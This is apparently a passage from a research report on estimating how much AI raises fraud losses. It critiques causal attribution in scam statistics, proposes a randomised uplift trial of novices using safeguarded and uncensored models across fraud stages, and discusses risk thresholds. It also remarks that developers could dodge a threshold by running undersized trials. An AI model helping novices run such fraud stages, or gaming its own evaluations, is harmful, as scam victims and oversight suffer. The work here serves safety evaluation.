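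| | Scams with payments to AI sellers | Other scams |
|---|---|---|
| Run by large groups | 60 | 44 |
| Run by small groups | 40 | 856 |
| Average revenue | $3.2 million | $720,000 |

The averages match the published ones almost exactly. The example requires only that more than half of the large groups and about one in 22 of the small ones buy AI. This is the selection bias that random assignment removes from a trial.

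Other figures in the testimony give good reason to suspect selection. Burns Koven also reports that scams using phishing kits are 688 times as "effective in dollar terms" as regular scams, and that scams using social media accounts bought in bulk are 238 times as effective. People who buy kits probably run much bigger operations than those who don't. It is very hard to believe that the kit itself multiplies a scammer's income by 688. The AI figure comes from the same method, so it deserves the same suspicion.

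Scams linked to AI sellers had median revenue of $4,838 a day, compared with $518 for scams without such links, and received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89. Both ratios are about nine, so the typical payment seems to be roughly the same size in each group. Burns Koven suggests that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once and makes the larger scams more persuasive. But having more staff could equally explain how scammers manage more victims, and if AI made scams much more persuasive, we might expect larger payments.

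Two features of the data could bias the gap between scams with and without AI links in opposite directions. Scams count as having no AI link if the scammers bought AI with an ordinary bank card, which would make the gap too small if AI does help. But investigators are more likely to find a transfer that leads to an AI seller when an operation makes more transfers, which would make the gap too large.

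Chainalysis may already hold the data needed to separate the effect of AI from the effect of group size. It would need the date of each scam's first payment to an AI seller, the scam's revenue before and after that date, and revenue over the same periods for scams with the same size and growth rate that had not yet bought AI. If the buyers' revenue rose from $4,000 to $5,000 a day while the matched scams' revenue rose from $4,000 to $4,600, the estimated effect of AI would be $400 a day, or about 9%, instead of a factor of 4.5. This estimate could still be too high, because a group may buy AI at the same time as it hires more people or finds a new source of victims. Records of other spending, such as advertising and bulk accounts, would help detect such changes.

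### One total and many causes

A rise in total losses is even harder to attribute. The losses reported to the FBI rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025, or 26%. If AI raised losses by a proportion a, and everything else together raised them by a proportion b, then

1.26 = (1 + a) × (1 + b)

That is one equation with two unknowns, so many combinations fit it equally well.

| Effect of AI | Effect of everything else | Total rise |
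|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 26% |
| 20% | 5% | 26% |
| 30% | −3% | 26% |

Nobody could tell from total losses alone whether AI had raised them by 10% in 2025, even though such an increase would have cost victims about $1.9 billion, more than twice the losses under the FBI's AI label.

Earlier years don't provide a stable baseline. According to the FBI's figures, losses grew by about 64% in 2021, 49% in 2022, 21% in 2023 and 33% in 2024. The two fastest years came almost entirely before the release of ChatGPT. Annual growth that varies by more than 40 points for other reasons could easily hide a 10-point effect from AI.

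Splitting total losses into the parts of the expected-loss formula helps a little. Losses can rise because there are more attempts, more successes or larger losses per success. In 2024, losses reported to the FTC rose 25% while the number of reports stayed about the same. The share of people reporting a fraud who had lost money rose from 27% to 38%. Together, these figures imply that about 41% more people reported losing money and that the average loss was about 11% smaller. More convincing scams would produce that pattern, but so would a change in who reports. For example, people may have grown so used to scam messages that they no longer report the ones they ignore.

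Chainalysis's totals also change after publication. Burns Koven could identify $14 billion of cryptocurrency scams in 2025 but expected the figure to pass $17 billion as investigators linked more payments to scams. That revision would be over 20%, so comparing a recent year's first estimate with an earlier year's revised one would understate growth.

### Comparing more and less exposed frauds

Researchers can better estimate AI's effect by comparing two kinds of fraud that respond to the same general conditions but differ in how much AI helps offenders. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. If losses from the kind AI helps more grow by 40% and losses from the other grow by 25%, AI raised losses from the first kind by an estimated 12% (1.40 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12). The calculation is valid only if both kinds would have grown at the same rate without AI.

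That assumption is hard to defend for types of fraud, as the FBI's figures for victims aged 60 and over illustrate. Their losses to romance and other confidence fraud rose by 50% between 2024 and 2025. Card and cheque fraud depends more on stolen details than on conversation, so it should be less exposed to AI, but losses from it rose by 113%. Using it as the comparison gives an estimate that AI *reduced* romance fraud losses by 29%. Losses to tech support fraud, which relies heavily on live phone calls, rose by only 6%, and using that as the comparison gives an estimate that AI increased romance fraud losses by 42%. Neither estimate is believable. To choose a comparison, researchers would need several years of data from before language models showing that losses from the two types of fraud moved together.

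Comparing fraud across languages may work better. Before chatbots, a criminal group that wanted to deceive people in Finnish or Icelandic had to find someone who wrote the language well, whereas English-speaking scammers were easy to recruit. AI should therefore have made more difference to fraud in languages with few speakers. Researchers could compare losses by language before and after good models became available, and also check whether changes in each language followed the date when models became fluent in it.

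The main weakness here is displacement. If scammers switch from British victims to Finnish ones, losses rise in Finland and fall in Britain. Both changes widen the gap, so AI would seem to have increased fraud even if the total stayed the same. Researchers would have to report the combined total as well as the gap. They would also need to ask the same survey questions in each country, because differences in reporting rates could otherwise produce the whole effect.

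### Model releases and account bans

A natural experiment uses an event that changes access to AI for reasons unrelated to fraud. The release of a capable open-weight model is one candidate, since the release date is known exactly and anyone can download the model. Researchers would check whether fraud rose soon afterwards, especially the kinds that the model makes easier.

However, offenders don't all adopt a new model at once, and a slow rise over many months looks just like the existing trend. Releases also come so close together that their effects would overlap.

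Account bans and service outages happen more suddenly. A ban hits one network while others continue as before, so researchers could use the others as a comparison group and track payments to both groups' wallets. But bans don't happen at random. An AI company usually bans a network after an investigation, and messaging services or police may act against the same people in the same week, so any of these actions could explain a fall in the network's income. The network may also quickly switch to another model.

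Payment data can reveal short interruptions in scams. Burns Koven reports that, since about 2022, daily payments to romance and investment scams have dropped noticeably during the seven-day Chinese New Year public holiday, after correction for trend and season. Chainalysis uses this as evidence that the scammers are in East and Southeast Asia. Researchers could use the same approach to test whether payments fall when a popular chatbot is unavailable.

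The effect of losing AI would probably be much smaller than that of sending the workers home. Suppose daily payments typically vary by 20% around their average for unrelated reasons, and an outage cuts them by 10%. Researchers would need about 31 days of outages for an 80% chance of detecting the fall:

n = (2.8 × 20% ÷ 10%)² ≈ 31

Outages rarely last a full day, so it could take years to collect that many. Long scams make the problem worse, because a conversation that AI would have helped today may not lead to a payment for weeks. The method would work better with data on messages sent, because message volume would change as soon as an outage began, but only the platforms have that data.

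### First-time offenders in court

None of these comparisons separates novices from experienced criminals, since victims rarely know who deceived them. Court records identify offenders and often include their previous convictions, occupation and education. If AI were drawing new people into fraud, the share of fraud defendants without a criminal record or relevant skills should rise, and rise faster than for offences where AI is of little use. Researchers could also record whether prosecutors found AI conversations on a defendant's devices and which tasks those conversations concerned.

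Court records cover only the offenders whom police catch, and novices may be easier to catch. Suppose 1,000 novices and 4,000 experienced fraudsters are active, and police catch 4% of the novices and 1% of the others. Each group would have 40 convictions, so novices would make up half of those convicted but only a fifth of the offenders. Now suppose AI doubles the number of novices to 2,000 and helps them avoid mistakes, so police catch only 2% of them. Court records would still show 40 novice convictions, the same as before.

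Convictions also come long after the crime, as in the OnlyFake case, so defendants sentenced this year may have used models several generations old. People convicted for the first time have often offended before. Many scammers who target Americans live in countries where they are unlikely to face a court, so the records would be most useful for studying domestic fraud, such as false loan applications and the use of stolen cards.

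## A trial design for fraud, worked through with numbers

Court records and loss statistics can't show what a novice would have managed without AI. A randomised trial can, but nobody has published one that covers the stages of a fraud. The design below is a proposal, and all its results are invented. It combines methods that researchers have used separately, such as random assignment from the cyber and biology trials and consenting recipients from the phishing experiments.

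### Who takes part

Researchers would randomly assign novices to three groups, all with web search. The first would have no AI, the second would have a leading commercial model with its normal safeguards, and the third would have an uncensored open-weight model. Everyone would work on the researchers' computers, which would block posting, messaging and copying files.

Comparing the commercial model with web search measures what an ordinary user gains, including the effect of refusals. Comparing the uncensored model with web search measures the gain for someone who has found and installed such a model. To isolate the effect of safeguards, the researchers would need a fourth group using the original version of the same open-weight model, with its safeguards intact. The commercial model is probably more capable than the uncensored one, so the gap between those two groups would reflect capability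 as well as safeguards.

About 20 experienced people, such as fraud investigators and staff who run phishing tests for companies, would do the same tasks with web search only. If 5% of recipients respond to novices without AI, 10% to novices with it and 15% to the experienced group, AI closes half the gap between novices and experienced people. This comparison is rough because the two groups also differ in ways other than experience.

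Web search alone is a weak baseline for people who can pay for help, so every participant could get a small budget to spend in a mock criminal shop. The shop would sell ready-made materials at realistic prices and sometimes fail to deliver. The control group would then have the choices a real beginner has, and the researchers could see whether participants use AI instead of buying materials or do both.

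The novices should have no experience of fraud and no background in sales, graphic design or banking. Before assigning them to groups, researchers would test their writing, persuasion and skill with AI, and train everyone in using AI. They would then balance the groups on the test results. Experts told Paskov and colleagues that participants know whether they have AI, so some of the measured effect may come from their expectations. Researchers can at least hide the assignment from the recipients and graders.

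### A harmless task for each stage

| Stage | Task | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Plan a fraud against residents of an invented town | Grade from investigators who don't know the group |
| Research on targets | Find facts about invented people on a closed social network | Share of facts found and correct |
| Falsification | Make an identity card for an invented country | Whether it passes a check built for the genuine card |
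| Engagement | Write to 20 consenting recipients | Share who do a harmless act |
| Evasion | Keep an account open on a mock marketplace | Days until moderators close it |
| Scaling | Handle as many conversations as possible in two hours | Number that reach a set standard |
| Cashing out | Move play money through a simulated bank | Net share kept |

For the engagement task, recipients would be paid volunteers who manage an invented person's inbox. Most messages would be genuine requests, and one would come from a novice. The harmless act would be approving a transfer of play credits. Recipients would know that some messages might be deceptive, but not which. They would earn a bonus for handling genuine requests correctly, because otherwise the best strategy would be to refuse everything.

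Everyone would start each stage with the same standard materials, even after failing the stage before. If novices had to use their own work, most might drop out early, leaving too few to measure performance at cashing out. But this design would miss the way a poor forgery in one stage of a real fraud can spoil a later one. A smaller group could attempt the whole sequence using their own work to check how much this matters.

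At every stage, researchers would record completion, quality, time, cost and whether the participant gave up. Giving up counts as failure, since discouragement stops many would-be offenders. Someone who quits after an hour looks fast, so it is better to divide the group's successes by all the hours its members spent. If ten novices spend 50 hours in total and produce five usable cards, the rate is one card per ten hours.

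### How many novices and recipients

Suppose 5% of recipients respond to novices with web search, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 10% with AI. They want an 80% chance of detecting it, using the usual 5% standard for significance. If every recipient's response were independent, each group would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

The 1.96 comes from the 5% standard. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only 5% of the time. Adding 0.84 raises the chance of detecting a real effect from 50% to 80%. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no responses vary at rates of 5% and 10%. The last bracket is the difference to be detected. Because it is squared, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed.

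The responses are not independent, though, because 20 recipients hear from the same novice and a good writer does well with most of them. Statisticians express this as a correlation, ρ, between the results of one novice's messages. With m recipients per novice, the sample must grow by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95

Each group therefore needs about 840 recipients (430 × 1.95), or 42 novices writing to 20 people each. Three groups need 126 novices and 2,520 recipients. The researchers could recruit fewer novices if each wrote to more people, but the reduction from each added recipient soon shrinks.

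| Recipients per novice | Design effect | Recipients per group | Novices per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.20 | 520 | 104 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 840 | 42 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 1,490 | 30 |
| 100 | 5.95 | 2,570 | 26 |

With ρ at 0.05, no number of recipients would bring the requirement below about 22 novices per group.

The value of 0.05 for ρ is a guess and may be too low. If 30% of novices give up and get no responses, that alone produces a correlation of about 0.05 when the average response rate is 10%. Differences in writing skill would raise it further. At ρ = 0.10, each group would need 63 novices instead of 42, so a pilot should estimate ρ before the main trial.

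Testing two AI groups against the same control group increases the chance of a false positive, so the researchers should use a stricter significance threshold of 2.5% for each test, which raises the number of novices needed to 51 per group. To allow for a fifth of them leaving the study for unrelated reasons, the researchers should recruit 64 per group, or 192 in all, somewhat more than the 157 participants in the cyber trial.

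If a trial of this size found response rates of exactly 5% and 10%, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points for the absolute uplift and from about 1.2 to 3.3 for the ratio of the two rates. A rise from 5% to 7% would mean 40% more responses, but detecting it would take about 215 novices per group, even before the two adjustments. A null result would therefore not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

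The other stages need their own sample sizes. For cashing out, if the net share kept rises from 13% to 32%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points between novices, about 39 novices per group would be enough. If each novice makes one identity card and the pass rate rises from 10% to 30%, the trial needs about 59 per group.

The researchers should publish their choice of main outcomes and tests before the trial starts, because small results in this field quickly turn into firm claims. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), for example, describes the 46% and 18% compliance rates in the romance scam experiment as "direct empirical evidence" that AI outperforms human operators, although those rates came from 22 people and two different requests.

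### From a response rate to annual losses

The trial measures responses to messages, so estimating losses requires further assumptions. Suppose a country has 10,000 novice fraudsters who each write to 500 people a year without AI. If 5% of recipients respond, 2% of responses lead to a payment and each payment is $1,000, the annual loss is $5 million. Doubling the response rate while the other figures stay the same would raise the loss to $10 million.

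AI would probably change other things at the same time. Net added losses are

baseline loss × [r × a × e × (1 − b) − 1] × (1 − d)

AI multiplies the response rate by r, the attempts per offender by a and the number of offenders by e. b is the share of losses that better defences prevent, and d is the share of the added losses that only replaces losses from other crime.

Suppose AI doubles both the response rate and the number of attempts per offender, brings in 20% more offenders, and prompts banks and platforms to prevent a quarter of the losses. Annual losses rise from $5 million to $18 million. If a quarter of that $13 million increase replaces losses from other crime, the net increase is about $9.8 million a year.

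The table varies one quantity at a time and keeps the rest at their middle values.

| Quantity | Lowest-loss value | Middle | Highest-loss value | Net added losses per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per offender | × 1 | × 2 | × 9 | $3.0 million to $57 million |
| Responses that lead to payment | 0.6% | 2% | 7.9% | $2.9 million to $38.5 million |
| Response rate | × 1.2 | × 2 | × 3.3 | $4.4 million to $18.5 million |
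| Losses prevented by better defences | 75% | 25% | None | $0.8 million to $14.3 million |
| Number of offenders | × 1 | × 1.2 | × 2 | $7.5 million to $18.8 million |
| Added losses that replace other crime | 50% | 25% | None | $6.5 million to $13 million |

The range for the response rate is the trial's own confidence interval. The ninefold rise in attempts comes from the German phishing trial, where software wrote about nine times as many emails an hour as the expert. The payment rates are the marketing figures from the 2024 phishing experiment. The range for defences comes from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to make companies' risk limits comparable. The last two ranges are guesses.

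The number of attempts per offender has the largest effect on estimated losses. The payment rate has the second-largest effect in dollars, but it raises losses with and without AI by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the estimate that losses multiply by 3.6 before displacement. How far attempts rise depends on what limits them. An offender who spends most of his time writing could send many times more messages with AI, while one who keeps losing accounts might send no more than before. If account closures held the increase to threefold, the top of the range would fall from $57 million to $16.5 million, and attempts would matter no more than the response rate. We may therefore learn more about losses from the evasion and scaling tasks than from the engagement task.

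Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in a larger modelling exercise, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimated the number of offenders, attempts per offender, success rates and damage for nine kinds of cyberattack. No single term dominated the uncertainty, and attempts per offender never contributed most to the change in losses. With the AI models of late 2025, estimated losses rose by the largest proportion in a scenario where an amateur gets into a company's email and alters the bank details on an invoice.

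The estimates for that scenario came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating several experts. The model predicted that the risk of detection and a lack of infrastructure would limit attempts, which is a reason to doubt the ninefold figure. But its estimates were based on AI's scores in hacking tests, because the researchers had no suitable test of social engineering. Nine human experts also made estimates, but only for a ransomware scenario. They disagreed far more about the number of offenders, the number of attempts and the amount of damage than about the probability of success. A trial can measure success rates fairly well, but it would do less to reduce the greater uncertainty about the other quantities.

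Changing several quantities together makes the range much wider. If every quantity took its lowest-loss value, fraud losses would fall by 70% before displacement, because better defences would far outweigh the help from AI. If every quantity took its highest-loss value, losses would rise by more than $1.1 billion. Both extremes are very unlikely, but reporting only a single figure such as $9.8 million would hide most of the uncertainty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores" for harms with many possible pathways. Publishing the table and the formula would let readers substitute their own assumptions.

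### Losses that replace other losses

Displacement happens when a new crime replaces another. A shoplifter who turns to AI-assisted fraud may stop stealing from shops, and if so, total crime rises by less than fraud does. Victims also have limited money. Someone who has lost all her savings to one scammer has none left for another to take, so part of what a more effective scammer earns may be money that other scammers would have taken.

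Suppose AI leads to 13,000 extra payments of $1,000, and a quarter of the victims would otherwise have lost the same amount to another scam. Net losses rise by $9.75 million instead of $13 million. A trial can't measure that share, because nobody in it is choosing between real crimes. Surveys that ask the same people about fraud and theft each year would help estimate it, as would interviews with convicted offenders about what they did before.

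Displacement doesn't always make the harm smaller. If offenders move from insured shops to pensioners, total losses may stay the same while suffering grows. Better defences can displace crime too. When one bank improves its checks, some offenders switch to another bank, so the fall in losses at the first bank overstates the benefit to the country. The estimates for b and d should therefore come from national figures.

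### A threshold for frequent small harms

Most AI developers use capability thresholds. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes these from risk thresholds, which define an unacceptable level of harm as a number. Either kind could be used for fraud.

A risk threshold could be a limit on added losses per year. Anterola and colleagues propose expected annual harm as the common measure for misuse, and compare their estimates with $1 billion. California law uses the same amount for a single incident. Almost no fraud would reach that amount in one incident, but an annual total adds up many small losses.

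In the example above, net added losses are 1.95 times the baseline, so they would pass the $1 billion limit if novices already caused about $513 million of losses without AI. That is only about 2.5% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI for 2025. Nobody knows the novices' share, so the same trial result could mean added losses above or below the limit.

In an illustrative estimate, Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to cybercrime losses. Three common crimes, phishing, business email compromise and commodity malware, account for 73% of this. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the added losses from those crimes, the total increase would still be $30.7 billion a year. But the researchers chose the inputs themselves, including how to divide a $500 billion global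 baseline among types of attack, and they describe the dominance of common crimes as a modelling choice. The estimate therefore isn't evidence that fraud will grow by that much.

A capability threshold could instead be based on the step where most novices fail. If that step is cashing out, the threshold could be a rise of at least five percentage points in the share who succeed at it. To avoid reacting to chance, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the rise would have to exceed five points. Suppose success rises from 10% to 30%. The model would cross the threshold with 100 novices per group, where the interval runs from about 9 to 31 points, but not with 42 per group, where it runs from about 3 to 37. Developers could therefore make crossing the threshold less likely by running small trials, so the rule should also set a minimum sample size.

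The bottleneck measure needs far fewer assumptions than annual losses, but it can miss a model that only increases the number of attempts. It may also point to the wrong stage once criminals find a way around the old obstacle. It may be best to use the bottleneck result to decide whether a model needs protections, and the loss estimate to decide how much to spend on them.

Either threshold needs a fixed baseline. If each of ten releases adds one point of uplift over the one before, none would cross a five-point threshold, but together they would add ten points. One expert Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. A comparison with the best freely available model is still useful because it shows what withholding or restricting a particular release would prevent.

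### Should fraud count as a dangerous capability?

Meta's current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* already lists significant financial loss through "scaled long form fraud, extortion, and scams" among its catastrophic outcomes. Its example abilities include laundering money with little human help and running tens of thousands of realistic accounts. If a model could contribute substantially to such an operation at much lower cost or in much less time than is possible without frontier AI, Meta says it will release the model only with safeguards that reduce the risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) quotes an earlier version of the framework, which referred to "widespread economic damage" from scaled fraud and scams.

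This threshold is about automation on a huge scale, so a model could help many separate novices without reaching it. Fraud also fits poorly with Meta's criteria, which, like OpenAI's, require harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's other safety processes cover harms that develop gradually or can be partly remedied.

The argument for inclusion is based on total harm and on how hard it is to reverse a release. Many small losses can add up to as much as one large one, and the victims are often less able to bear them. A company can improve the safeguards on its service after complaints arrive, but it can't recall an open-weight model. If such a model removes the bottleneck for novices, banks and platforms must deal with the consequences for as long as anyone keeps a copy. Waiting for losses to appear in statistics is therefore much riskier for open-weight models than for commercial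 chatbots.

One argument against including common crimes is that companies have limited staff for testing, so the addition could take effort away from biological weapons, where a mistake would be far worse. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes. The abilities that help a scammer are also hard to separate from ordinary ones. For example, a model that can't write a warm, persuasive message in fluent Finnish is worse for nearly all its users. Finally, banks can delay suspicious payments whichever model the offender used, so spending on bank controls may prevent more fraud than spending the same amount on model refusals.

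These objections are good reasons not to halt a model's development over fraud, but weaker reasons not to measure how much the model helps people commit it. A lower tier could require developers to report uplift in fraud and add safeguards, without requiring the security measures meant for weapons risks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators make developers report their models' potential uplift in cyberattacks, and the same duty could extend to fraud. The strictest requirements should apply before a developer releases a model's weights openly, while it can still decide not to.

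### Approval and dangerous material

The trial would ask nearly 200 people to practise parts of a crime. An ethics board would need to consider the risks to the recipients, the novices and anyone a novice might later defraud. Using invented banks, countries and victims reduces the risk to later victims, because the finished materials have no direct use outside the trial. The novices may still learn something, so the researchers shouldn't tell them which methods worked best. The researchers should also exclude anyone with a fraud conviction, though screening can't show who will later decide to commit fraud.

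Recipients can agree beforehand that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. Gressel and colleagues used such an arrangement, called authorised deception, and explained everything afterwards. A trained person should read each message before it goes out and stop any that contains threats or is likely to cause distress. The researchers should count stopped messages separately for each group. If they stop 3% of messages in the control group and 12% in the uncensored group, leaving those messages out could make the uncensored model look less effective than it is.

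The uncensored model needs the tightest control. The researchers could run it on computers that block copying of its answers, keep the records encrypted, and delete material they no longer need. Publishing the name of the model that helped novices most would tell offenders which one to download, but other researchers need the name to repeat the trial. Mai and colleagues offer their prompts, detailed scoring rules and code only to verified researchers, and the trial's researchers could share the model's name and the full trial records in the same way. They could publish the overall uplift and give the results for each bottleneck to banks and developers.

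### Repeating the trial

New models will probably be released before the first results are ready. The researchers could run a full trial about twice a year and automated tests in between, which is the schedule proposed after the laboratory trial in biology. A large jump in an automated score would be a reason to run the next trial sooner.

Each new trial should include a group that uses the same open-weight model as before. Its weights don't change, so a different result must come from the novices, the recipients, the rest of the set-up or chance. Suppose novices using the old model get a 10% response rate in the first year and 8% in the second, when those using a new model get 12%. Comparing the new model with the first-year result suggests a gain of two points, but comparing the two models in the same year gives four, probably because recipients have become warier. Each trial also needs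 a new web-search group, since search engines and people's skills change too.

Repeated trials would also allow a check on the loss estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly figures show no effect, researchers can review its assumptions. For fraud, the comparison should use victim surveys rather than counts of reported AI incidents because, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cautions, growth in records is not the same as growth in incidents. Even good surveys can't separate AI from other causes, so they could more easily expose a prediction that is far too high than confirm one that is roughly right.
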